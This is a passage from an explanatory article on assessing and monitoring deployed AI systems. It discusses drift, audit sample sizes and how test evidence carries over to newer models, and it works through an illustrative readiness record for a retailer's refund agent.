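That is why the highest levels require monitoring. Lavin and colleagues want operators to check for poor data, data drift (a change in the inputs) and concept drift (a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers, as when the retailer revises its refund policy). One of their examples is a NASA project that uses cameras to detect meteors. Smoke and unusual clouds can affect its results, and fireflies cause false detections at the stations in Australia and New Zealand. Lavin and colleagues also require regular reviews after deployment, at intervals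 that depend on the system.

Monitoring can miss a decline if it checks too few cases. Suppose staff audit 50 random settlements a week and raise an alarm if they find 14 or more errors in four weeks. If the agent's true error rate is 4%, they will raise a false alarm in about 3% of four-week periods. If the rate doubles to 8%, they will detect the change in only about three-quarters of four-week periods.

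### What carries over to a successor

Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability lasts longer than evidence that it lacks one. A reader commenting on SecureBio's post pointed out that if one model gave people substantial help, a more capable successor presumably would too, so the open question is whether its safeguards work. A finding of no substantial help expires with the next model. For a buyer, even evidence that a model can do a particular job may not carry over, because an update that improves the model in general can make it worse at that job.

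SecureBio hopes that benchmarks can help researchers apply some findings about one generation of models to the next. If researchers test old and new models on the same benchmark before it becomes too easy, they can maintain an unbroken series of measurements. The series is useful only to the extent that benchmark scores predict performance on the real task, and they may predict it less well for a new model.

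| Change | Results that need new tests | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| New model or instructions | All success rates | The description of the job, the scoring rule, the list of difficult cases |
| New tool | Tasks that use the tool, and a sample of the others | Findings about how customers write and behave |
| New user group | Results that depend on what users say or do | Tests of the software alone |
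| New workload | The overall success rate | Success rates for each type of request |

### A completed grading record

Lavin and colleagues record each technology's level on a "TRL Card", together with its owners, data, test results, assumptions and known weaknesses. Their example card, for a system that examines images of brain tissue, effectively includes an expiry condition. It lists an assumption that images in use come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, and a warning that a new source means retraining the whole model.

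The record below adds explicit expiry conditions and a next test. It also fills in two details of the refund example: the supplier wrote the simulated requests, and nobody has yet established whether it may use customers' photographs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 of the refund agent, with the model, instructions and tools listed in the contract |
| Full claim | Correctly settles at least 95% of all refund requests without staff approval; a referral to staff counts as a failure |
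| Narrower claim | Correctly settles at least 95% of low-value requests, with staff releasing the payments |
| Unacceptable failure | Any payment to the wrong person |
| Public benchmark | 460 of 500 correct (95% interval 89.3% to 94.1%); level 3 |
| Simulated copy | 2,880 of 3,000 correct (95.2% to 96.6% if the requests are independent); level 4 |
| Pilot | 57 of 60 correct (86% to 98%); level 7 before caps, for the narrower claim only |
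| Known defects | Nobody compared the pilot's requests with the usual mix of low-value requests (cap of 6); staff may have corrected errors before the count |
| Missing information | Permission to use customers' photographs |
| Level for the full claim | 4 |
| Level for the narrower claim | 6 if the use of photographs is lawful, possibly 4 if not |
| Probability that the full claim is true | 60%, the retailer's own judgment; unsupervised use requires 90% |
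| Decision | Continue with low-value requests while staff release every payment, provided the supplier confirms its permission to use the photographs; no unsupervised payments |
| Monitoring | Staff audit 50 random settlements a week, recording the agent's decision before any correction |
| The grade expires if | The model, instructions, tools or refund policy change; the retailer adds a new country or customer group; difficult requests exceed 10% of the total; an audit finds 14 errors in four weeks; the agent selects the wrong person for a payment; or six months pass |
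| Next step | Ask the supplier for written proof of permission to use the photographs |
| Next test worth buying | 460 live requests drawn at random from all values, with the agent's decisions recorded before staff see them and scored after the period for complaints ends |
| Most the retailer should pay for it | $19,500 |
| What that test can't settle | Rare payments to the wrong person: even none in 460 would leave a rate of up to about 0.65% possible |
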